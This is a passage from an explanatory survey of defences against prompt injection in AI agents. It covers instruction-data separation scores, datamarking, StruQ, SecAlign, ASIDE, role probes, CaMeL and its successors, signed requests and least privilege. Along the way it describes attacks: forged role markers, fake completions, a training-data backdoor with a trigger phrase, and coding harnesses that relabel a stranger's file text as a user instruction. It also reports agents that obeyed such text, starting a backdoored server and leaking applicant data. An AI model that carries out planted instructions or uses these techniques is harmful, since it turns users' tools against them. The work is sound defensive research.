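The next table gives overall scores on IHEval, a broader test with conflicts between system messages, user messages, earlier conversation and tool results. HieraCRO is a retraining method.

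| Model | No defence | V-Steer | V-Steer with the ranking stated in the prompt | HieraCRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.8 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 38.3 | 47.6 | 46.5 |

V-Steer roughly matches training on these models and adds about 1% to the time per token. But the models are old, and even the best score leaves about a third of the test unsolved. On the safety part of IHEval, one training method scored 85.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the best version of V-Steer scored 75.4.

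In principle, steering could help with role spoofing. A forged user message inside a web page is still part of the web page, so software that tracks where the page begins and ends could weaken the message however convincing it looks. Zeng and colleagues' results come from fixed benchmark conflicts, so they don't show whether an attacker could write text that stays influential at a quarter of its normal strength.

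The software also has to identify which words to weaken. The most precise version of V-Steer weakens only the conflicting instructions, but they have to be labelled, and an attacker won't do that. A simpler version weakens the whole lower-ranked message, including the parts the model needs. With the default settings, this version cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. A gentler setting cut it only to 64.2% and still raised compliance on one set of simple conflicts from 6.8% to 60.6%. An agent summarising a hostile web page would face the same trade-off, because the page contains both the attack and the information the user asked for.

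## Can a model be built to keep instructions and data apart?

V-Steer applies the software's record of who wrote what to a model that was never trained to use it. A more ambitious approach is to build or retrain the model to use that record, with one input for instructions and another for data, which is roughly what Willison wanted in 2022. Models that several groups have made this way follow planted instructions less often than ordinary models do, but most of the tests used attacks that weren't designed to defeat them.

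### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction and some data, which returns a probability for every possible reply. They take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short request unrelated to the task. The separation score compares the model's behaviour with the probe in the data and with the probe in the instruction:

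sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and E averages over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joins its two inputs scores zero because it gives the same replies whether the probe is in the instruction or the data. The score is high when a model separates the inputs well, carrying out the probe in the instruction but treating it only as text in the data.

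There are far too many possible replies to calculate this directly. The researchers therefore pair each probe with a "witness", a word that is likely to appear only if the model carries out the probe. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains "murder", the model answered the probe. This gives two scores that anyone can calculate from the replies:

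- Utility is the share of all cases in which the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction.
- Separation is the share of those cases in which the witness does not appear when the probe is in the data.

A separation score means little without the utility score, because a model that rarely manages to answer the probe has few chances to fail.

The test set, SEP, has 9,160 cases. Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% for separation when the system message held the instruction and the user message held the data. More capable models often did worse. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, perhaps because a stronger model can do the task in the instruction and the one in the data at once. The test is a little unfair to all nine models, since developers train chat models to answer user messages.

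The researchers then tried to improve the scores. The table gives averages for the seven open-weight models.

| Method | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best handwritten prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Prompt found by automated search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning separated instructions from data well but made the models less useful. Llama 2's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. GPT-4 with a handwritten prompt did best, scoring 95.3% for separation and 96.6% for utility, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. It still carried out roughly 400 probes that it should have ignored.

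All these models are obsolete, but the measure is still useful because it needs no attacker. Its probes are harmless questions with no forged markers, so a high score shows that a model usually treats data as data, but not that it will do so under attack.

### Marking the outside text

The shallowest methods change only the text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), from Microsoft, describes several ways to make outside text look different. In delimiting, the application's developer picks symbols for the software to put before and after a document, and uses the system message to instruct the model never to obey anything between them. An attacker who knows the symbols can type the closing one. Random separators deal with that particular problem.

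In datamarking, the software instead inserts a special token throughout the document and tells the model that it has done so. An attacker can't escape by closing the block early, because the software marks whatever they write. The software could also encode the whole document, for instance in Base64. Planted text wouldn't look like an instruction until the model decoded it, but the model would have to be good at decoding.

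*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google tried a version of datamarking on Gemini, inserting a control token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. This made Gemini less likely to follow injections and mostly preserved the quality of its summaries. But when Google's researchers varied the settings, they found that the method worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases, so it seems to garble the attack more than it marks the text as data.

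That matters because an attacker can look for wording that still works after the garbling, but no wording should be able to remove a true label. The loss in performance probably also depends on the task. A foreign token every eight characters interferes less with summarizing a text than with handling a program or a bank account number.

Marking on its own gave little protection in the 2024 tests of FATH, but the models there had never learned what the delimiters meant.

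### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (2024) combines a marked format with training. A program called the secure front-end separates the instruction from the data in every prompt with reserved tokens, instead of the hash signs and ordinary words used in an older public format. It also deletes anything in the data that looks like one of these delimiters. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one delimiter can join the text on either side into a new one. Without this filter, an attacker could fake the end of the model's answer and start a new instruction.

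Whoever runs the front-end therefore controls the signal, even if its format is public. But the filter looks for particular strings, so it would let through the ordinary tokens that Zhan and colleagues substituted for reserved markers. They tested ordinary chat models, so it is an open question whether the substitutes would work on a model trained with StruQ.

The training teaches the model what the two parts mean. Each example x contains a genuine instruction, some data and an injected instruction placed in the data. Let y_w be the right reply, which answers the genuine instruction, and y_l the wrong one, which answers the injected instruction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, write StruQ's objective as minimising, over all examples, the sum of

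−log Pr(y_w | x)

In words, training makes the right reply more probable. It never shows the model the wrong reply, so nothing pushes that reply down directly.

*SecAlign* (2024) adds the missing half through preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. For each example it minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(y_w | x) ÷ π₀(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) ÷ π₀(y_l | x) ) ] )

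Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy made before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues set β, which scales the comparison, to 0.1. The loss falls when the right reply becomes more likely than it was for the frozen copy, and when the wrong reply becomes less likely.

At the start of training, the two models assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the right reply and cuts the probability of the wrong one to a thousandth of its starting value. The bracket is then 0.69 + 6.91 = 7.60, multiplying by β gives 0.76, and the loss falls to about 0.38. Most of that improvement comes from suppressing the wrong reply, and StruQ's objective has no term for that.

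Chen and colleagues trained three small models with each method and tested them on 500 phishing cases. The middle columns of the table show results for the most successful of five stock attacks, one of which is a fake completion. The last two columns show results for an attack the team designed.

| Model | No defence, stock attack | StruQ, stock attack | SecAlign, stock attack | StruQ, backdoor | SecAlign, backdoor |
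|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 25.2% | 0.4% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2% | 7.0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 39.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 98.2% |

SecAlign cut the success rate of the stock attacks to nearly zero, but none of those attacks adapts to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives good reason to distrust such a low score against fixed attacks.

In the backdoor attack, before writing a malicious web page, the attacker poisons 2% of the examples used to teach the model to follow instructions, so that the model learns to obey any instruction placed between two copies of a trigger phrase. In the experiment, the developer applied StruQ or SecAlign after the poisoning, and neither removed the backdoor. The front-end's filter doesn't help either, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

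An attacker who controls only a product review can't do this, but it is a realistic worry for a developer who trains on public datasets or pays strangers to write examples. The attack shows that these methods teach a tendency that other training can override, though not that SecAlign fails against ordinary outsiders. A database's separation of commands from usernames doesn't depend on training, so bad examples can't weaken it.

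### What Meta-SecAlign changes

Preference training can also teach a model things its developers didn't intend. For example, if every injection in the training data sits at the end of a document, the model may learn to neglect the ends of documents. It may also pick up another model's style if that model wrote the preferred replies.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) uses the same kind of preference optimisation but changes how the training examples are made. For each instruction and its data, it takes a second, unrelated instruction with its own data and inserts both at a random position in the first instruction's data. Before training, the model itself writes both replies. The preferred reply is its answer to the first task with no injection present, and the rejected reply is its answer to the second task.

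The two changes aim to alter how the model responds to injections and as little else as possible. *Meta-SecAlign* claims that they greatly improve the balance between security and usefulness, with no extra computation when the model runs. The method resembles OpenAI's context ignorance from 2024, which also trained a model to answer as if it had never seen the planted instruction. Under both methods, the model still infers from the prompt's markers which part is data, and a given word has the same vector in either part.

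### Rotating the data

In an ordinary model, the word "send" starts with the same vector whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email, and later layers have to infer its source from context. Instructional segment embedding, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a learned vector to each token according to its role.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation instead. The software labels each piece of the input as instruction or data. Instruction tokens keep their normal vectors, while the model turns every data vector by 90 degrees. It does this by taking the numbers in pairs, swapping them and changing a sign:

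(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotation is fixed and adds no trainable parameters, but the developer has to fine-tune the model to use it. This took the researchers two to three hours on eight high-end processors.

Knowing all of this gives an attacker little direct advantage. An email program labels every incoming email as data, so it rotates an attacker's words along with the rest, and no text in the email can prevent that. This method is the closest thing so far to the separate slots of a parameterised query. However, the label only marks the text as data for the model, which can still follow instructions in the rotated text.

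Zverev and colleagues trained six base models on about 52,000 ordinary examples that contained no attacks. They compared ASIDE with segment embeddings and with an ordinary design with reserved delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data. ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than the ordinary design on separation and was about as useful on most models. The table gives average attack success rates on two sets of indirect injections, BIPIA and one based on StruQ. The averages for segment embeddings come from the published results for each model.

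| Test | Ordinary design | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, injection after the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, injection before and after the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

On the last test, nearly all of ASIDE's average improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other four models averaged about 50% under the ordinary design and 49% under ASIDE. Qwen3's results under the ordinary design also varied a great deal between training runs. ASIDE helped less with direct injections, lowering their success rates by about nine points on two benchmarks, by under three on a third, and not at all on a fourth.

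There is better evidence that the rotation itself makes the model more resistant to injection. When the researchers gave only the injected words their unrotated vectors in a trained ASIDE model, leaving the text unchanged, the model followed the injection almost twice as often. They also trained a simple classifier to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With segment embeddings, the classifier's accuracy was perfect at the first layer but later fell to about the level of the ordinary design, which may explain why that method achieved so little. With ASIDE, the classifier stayed more accurate throughout.

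Even so, the model doesn't always follow the label. Qwen3 8B with ASIDE scored 71.4% for separation, so it carried out more than a quarter of the harmless probes it could answer.

ASIDE also needs a clean division between instructions and data. If a user pasted an article into the chat, the software would label the article as an instruction. The researchers tested single exchanges rather than long agent sessions, and left additional levels of authority to future work. A coding agent that should follow a project's AGENTS.md file but ignore a stranger's comment would need at least one more level.

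### Position gaps and separate streams

Models also receive a number for each token's position. According to Zhan and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zihao Wang and others found that fine-tuned models identified roles partly through shortcuts, such as the type of task or how close a passage was to the start of the text. Wang's group responded by marking role boundaries in the position numbers.

For example, if the system message ended at position 50, the user's message might start at 300 rather than 51. The software assigns these numbers, so even an attacker who imitates a boundary perfectly doesn't create the gap that comes with a real one. The gap only helps if training teaches the model to rely on it.

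Edelman and colleagues also describe a 2026 design by Su and others that gives each role its own stream instead of joining everything into one sequence, so that training shows the model directly which tokens belong to which role. This change, the largest of all, removes the single sequence that made role confusion possible, but developers would have to adapt the model and its surrounding software to a new format.

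These designs should resist forged markers well, because the true role reaches the model through a channel that the attacker's text can't alter. But Edelman and colleagues point out that the reports on segment embeddings, position gaps and separate streams include no tests against forged special tokens. Their own toy model came to rely on fake markers even though it had real ones, so these designs may be vulnerable too.

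ASIDE isn't on their list, but its tests come closest to filling the gap. They include a StruQ attack that places a fake completion before the injection and exploits knowledge of the application's template. Of the three designs tested, only ASIDE gave consistent protection against this attack, although all three did about equally well against the simpler ones. This is encouraging, but the attack fakes only a completion, and there seems to be no published test of any of these designs against a whole conversation forged in the model's own markers.

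### Comparing the model's belief with the record

A developer who can't redesign a model can still check whether it has mistaken where a piece of text came from. The server has a record that a web page arrived as a tool result, so if the model's internal state suggests that part of the page came from the user, something is wrong. Edelman and colleagues built a detector on this idea, using role probes like those Ye and colleagues had used to study role confusion.

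They trained their probes on fake conversations with genuine markers and realistic sequences of user, assistant and tool messages, but filled the messages with random tokens. The training data contained no attacks. The probe learned to predict whether each token was in a tool message, using the hidden states from every layer of the model. Random text worked better than ordinary text, probably because it gave the probe no writing style to rely on.

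In use, the detector gives a tool result the score of its most suspicious token. Averaging the token scores would let an attacker hide a short forgery in a long, harmless page.

In tests on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the detector could catch more than 99% of forged messages without flagging any of 2,156 clean runs. It did better than probes trained on real injections and than the best of more than a hundred probes built in the style of Ye and colleagues. Asking the model who had sent a passage also worked well at first, but that check was easy to manipulate.

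These error rates are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the alarm threshold from the test results, whereas a developer has to choose it in advance. Even with no false alarms in 2,156 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 700, which would matter to a service that reads millions of pages. The test also left out forgeries that never fooled the model in eight attempts. This is reasonable because those do no harm, but it means the 99% isn't a share of all attacks.

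The detector takes little compute and doesn't change the model's answers. It needs access to the model's internal states, so a customer who only sends text to a closed model can't add it. It also can't catch an injection that works even when the model correctly identifies who is speaking, such as a plausible instruction in a document that the user asked the model to follow. The published tests include many styles of forgery, but not an attacker who searches for text that fools both the model and the detector.

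Anthropic already uses probes in its products. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 describes them as a layer that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. Anthropic tested them with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, on which it had already practised against earlier models. The table gives results for models that reason before acting.

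| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the probes cut successful attacks from about 45 in 8,000 attempts to about 14. An attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in a tenth of the scenarios. The probes had almost no effect on attacks against Mythos 5, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose, presumably by chance. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, the probes lowered the success rate from 0.54% to 0.25% with reasoning. Without reasoning, the rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%, a difference of one attack.

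The system card's best result is for web browsing, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That test combined the probes with a second safeguard that blocks dangerous actions, so the result can't be attributed to the probes alone. The published rates also cover injections in general and don't show how many involved a forged speaker, so they don't contradict the AgentDojo tests by Edelman and colleagues, in which Opus 5 obeyed a forged user about as often as a real one.

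## Can the software around the model make a forged message harmless?

Developers can design the software around the model to limit what a fooled model can do, on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes succeed. Probes, special training and new architectures aim instead to stop attackers from fooling the model. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers who limit the damage this way. To do so, their designs deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

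*The Framing Gap* (2026) gives some evidence that restricting a model's powers works better than labelling the text it reads. In its tests, reworded data-theft attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time with no defence, 38.8% when outside text arrived in a separate role, and 32.5% against SecAlign. Splitting the work between two models stopped these attacks, because the model that read the web page never had access to the secret.

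### Two models with different powers

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes this kind of split. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but is never given outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them and keeps the outside text in numbered variables.

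If the user wants a summary of an email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as variable 1. It then requests a summary of variable 1, which the controller gets from the quarantined model and stores as variable 2, and instructs the controller to show variable 2 to the user. The privileged model receives the variables' names but not their contents, so a forged user message in the email never reaches the model that has the tools. In the tomato page example, the quarantined model might still recommend marigolds, but it has no tools to order them with.

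Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks outside text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It doesn't help a user who pastes an attacker's text into the chat.

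Google DeepMind later found another weakness. The quarantined model can't choose the actions, but it can supply their details, such as the address an email is sent to. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues addressed this with a system called CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning").

### An email from a false administrator

Suppose a user asks an assistant to look in the latest email about an audit, find out which report the auditors need and where to send it, and then send it. The latest email is from an attacker who claims to be an administrator and says that reports must now go to an outside archive. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

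1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts a file name and an address, fetches the file and sends it to the address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a file name and an address. The forgery fools it, so it returns the attacker's address.
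4. The interpreter tags both values with their source, the email. Tags can also record who may read a value.
5. Before sending the file, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool, which allows only trusted recipients. The attacker's address comes from an untrusted source and isn't one the user has approved, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

The check in step 5 blocks the theft. With only the original dual-model pattern, the assistant would have sent the report to the attacker. The assistant could not have deleted the user's files even if the false administrator had also demanded it, because the program has no line that deletes files.

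Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, praised the design for relying on established security engineering instead of adding more AI. He was less happy that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and he worried that users who see too many approval requests will start agreeing to everything.

The tags have to survive when the program combines or transforms values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe a simple rule for this. They rank sources from most to least trusted: the program's own fixed text, the user, outside tools, and the quarantined model. A value y calculated from x₁ to xₙ gets the least trusted label among them:

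label(y) = max(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ))

An address that the quarantined model extracts from an email stays untrusted even if the program later changes it to lower case or joins it to a trusted name. This protection does not require keeping the rule or the policy secret, because neither depends on how convincing the email looks.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL is designed to guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which tool calls the program can make and in what order. Outside text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one.

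This still allows a forged message to deceive the user. If the user asks for a summary of the audit email, the assistant can report that an administrator has moved the deadline, and no policy will block the summary. The user may then act on the false deadline. CaMeL also can't protect the recruiter from the CV trick, because the quarantined model has to read the CV to score it. The false approval is one of the permitted answers, and its tag correctly records that it came from a model that had read the CV.

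False information can also send the program down the wrong branch. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking. The planner has to prepare for many situations it can't see, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A malicious advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it, even though the planner never reads the advertisement and the program runs exactly as written. Policies are less useful here than with email, because a click has no fixed meaning and might close a notice or buy a product.

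CaMeL's software can also fall short of its design. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that its tracking can miss some indirect leaks of secret information. They built an alternative in which every value carries a label throughout, and verified its guarantee with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Roughly, changing the data the labels are meant to isolate can't change the probabilities of what an observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Programmers can relax the labels with an explicit command, so a reviewer can see where they made an exception.

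### How much useful work is left?

CaMeL blocks attacks well, but it also prevents agents from finishing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the paper's own system. The rerun required changes to CaMeL's released code, so this may not be CaMeL's best possible result.

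How much CaMeL reduces task completion also depends on the underlying model. On the same 97 tasks, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that undefended agents completed between 22.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) and 88.7% (GPT-5.5). A fair comparison therefore needs the same model with and without CaMeL. They made this comparison on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

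Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch that too. A CaMeL agent can do this only if the planner anticipated needing the second file. The planner also needs to know in advance what form each tool's results will take, so the researchers had to add this to the tools' descriptions.

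These figures don't include the effect of security policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any, so their agents wouldn't have had the recipient check that stopped the false administrator. When Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with and without policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed half as many tasks with them. A developer who wants the stronger guarantee therefore can't expect the milder figures from tests without policies.

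*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on newly generated attack cases. The attack success rate was 17.5% with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but agents using CaMeL completed only 27.5% of their tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90% of their tasks. The attack rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. A filter offers no guarantee against an attacker who adapts to it.

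CaMeL also requires more computation. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task.

### Cheaper versions

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call, by which time it may have used many tokens on a plan that could never succeed. CaMeLoT maps the program's possible paths and searches them for a violation. If it finds one, it sends a description of the offending path to the planner, which can try again.

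This also allows rules about a whole task, such as requiring approval at some point before a security team's agent disconnects a computer from the network. The method treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe programs. The checks during the run are still needed because some facts, such as who may read a particular file, aren't known until then.

Garby and colleagues made policy enforcement interfere less with an agent's tasks. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks with its checks on throughout as CaMeL did without policies. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The same comparison would be useful in AgentDojo's other three environments, where agents handle more free text.

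Computer use still requires long, complex programs. Foerster and colleagues' programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches per task, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of backup steps that never ran. Their agent reached at most 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents.

### When the harness supplies the false label

CaMeL's planner works from the user's request, so the system depends on the harness correctly identifying what the user said. The harness can make mistakes here even when nobody forges a message. *When Context Gets Root* describes how coding harnesses pass work from a main agent to a sub-agent, a second copy of the model with its own context. The main agent writes the task, but the harness usually presents it to the sub-agent as a user message. If the main agent copied the task from a file in a stranger's project,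 the harness gives the stranger's text a genuine user label.

In one example, Codex with GPT-5.5 read a file that contained an instruction to start a server with an obvious back door. The main agent inspected the code and refused. When it passed the job to a sub-agent instead, the sub-agent started the server. The sub-agent was following its instruction hierarchy correctly. Even a perfect detector of role confusion would not have flagged this, because the model attributed the instruction to the speaker shown in the label.

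The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode, each with a different model. The attacker controlled only files in a project that the user asked the agent to set up. There were 13 objectives:

| Type of harm | Attacker's objectives |
|---|---|
| Stolen information | Take a service's API key; copy the data that keeps a user logged in; send a phishing email; take data from a remote computer |
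| Tampering | Redirect code downloads and uploads through the attacker's server; install a false security certificate; download and run an untrusted program |
| Disruption | Delete an application's database; delete the developer's tools; stop a program that watches for altered files; schedule repeated requests for a botnet |
| Remote control | Open a command line to the network; add the attacker's key for remote login |

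All 13 succeeded on all six harnesses within ten attempts. Once the harness had relabelled the text as a user message, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average, excluding attempts in which the main agent never passed the text on. With those attempts included, the success rate ranged from 31.7% on one Claude Code configuration to 100% on Codex.

In another version, the attacker's text became part of a custom sub-agent's system prompt. Once the sub-agent was installed, this attack succeeded in 80.3% of attempts on average. The researchers measured installation separately. On Kimi, for example, installation worked 84.6% of the time and the later attack 86.7%, so both would succeed about 73% of the time if they were independent. The 80.3% also comes from prompts that didn't state the harmful purpose. When the prompt stated it openly, Claude Code carried out none of the 13 objectives,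 while OpenCode carried out all of them.

Automated approval did not reliably prevent these attacks, because the reviewing model relied on the same misleading labels.

Forged markers did much worse on the same harnesses. Text in the style of ChatInject achieved three of the 13 objectives on Gemini CLI and none on the other five harnesses, and some models pointed out the fake markup. The models could often spot an imitation of a user message, but they had no way to tell when a harness had put a real user label on the wrong text. An attacker needs to know when a harness relabels text, but five of the six are open source, so the attacker can read their code.

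Some harnesses also let an agent save a long-term goal or schedule a task, and later feed the saved text back to the model as a user message. Harnesses differ in how much authority they give instruction files. Codex loads AGENTS.md at the user's level, while Kimi and OpenCode load it at the level of the system prompt.

### Keeping a record of origin

The harness can prevent this by recording where each piece of text came from and keeping that record whenever it copies, saves or forwards the text. A task that came from a downloaded file would then reach the sub-agent marked as file content, even if the main agent sent it.

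Using CaMeL for each agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled the database's contents safely as data, but the coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent's planner treated the planted instruction as part of its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

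The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into two parts: an instruction that the receiving planner can read, and a set of named values that it can use but not see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags when they pass between agents. The coordinator would have to ask the third agent to send "the provided content" to the recipient, and pass it the summary separately as a named value.

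The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the tools, with 949 attack cases per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate agents had passed from one agent to another, as the planted database instruction did. The attacks were fairly weak, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the result is better evidence that the design's logic is sound than that it would resist a determined attacker. On AssetOpsBench, the extra restriction lowered performance by 3.2 percentage points beyond the drop caused by CaMeL itself.

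A coding harness would find it harder to keep such a record. Its main agent reads files and then writes tasks in its own words, so any task it writes could contain an attacker's idea. A strict harness would have to treat everything the agent writes after reading its first unfamiliar file as untrusted, and the agent could then delegate very little. CaMeL avoids this by never showing its planner the files, but a programmer often wants an agent to read a project before deciding what to do.

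### Signed requests

A system that performs an important action can also demand proof of authority that no model can write. With a digital signature, the user's device holds a private key and the receiving system holds a matching public key. The device shows the user the exact action, such as sending a particular report to a particular address, and signs it if the user agrees. The receiving system accepts a request m with signature s only if

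Verify(public key, m, s) = true, and the one-time number in m is new.

The one-time number stops an attacker from reusing an old request. Signing requests follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the false administrator can know the format of a signed request and still not produce a valid one. Unlike FATH's secret tags, the private key never enters the model's context, so the model can't reveal it or use it on an attacker's behalf.

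Somebody has to issue the keys, replace lost ones and change every receiving system to check signatures. The user also has to read what they sign, so Willison's worry about approval fatigue applies here too. A signature shows that the user's key was used to approve an action, but not that the user understood it or had true information. Signing a vague request also gives little protection, because a signed instruction to deal with today's email could cover almost anything.

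### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. For the audit request, it might be able to read one mailbox, open one folder and send one message to an approved address. If the harness set these permissions before the agent read an administrator's email, the agent couldn't delete files, however convincing the email was.

Progent, a system that lets developers write such limits for an agent's tools, leaves the agent more useful than CaMeL does. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, an agent using Progent completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. But Progent let through at least 20 of the 629 attacks, because a permitted tool can still do harm, for example when an agent that is allowed to send one email sends the wrong one.

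Limits are also hard to set when the user hasn't decided what the agent should do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an automated attacker that saw only whether each attempt worked. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all the stock attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, only Progent remained effective against this attacker. Across the tests, attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. No list of permissions can separate the user's wishes from the attacker's if the user leaves the choice to the document.

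### Confirmation from the system that acted

A model's output saying that it has sent a file is weak evidence, so the harness should check on the mail server whether the message was sent, to whom and with which attachment. AgentDojo scores attacks in a similar way. The harness needs its own connection to the server and has to compare the result with the user's request without going through the model. Otherwise, an attacker could fake the confirmation the way Choi and colleagues faked the record of a code check.

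This check adds a delay and requires a reliable record from every system the agent uses. It also usually happens after the action, so it may reveal a theft without preventing it. For some outputs, no such record exists. A recruiter can confirm a candidate's degree with the university, but no server records whether a model assessed the CV fairly.
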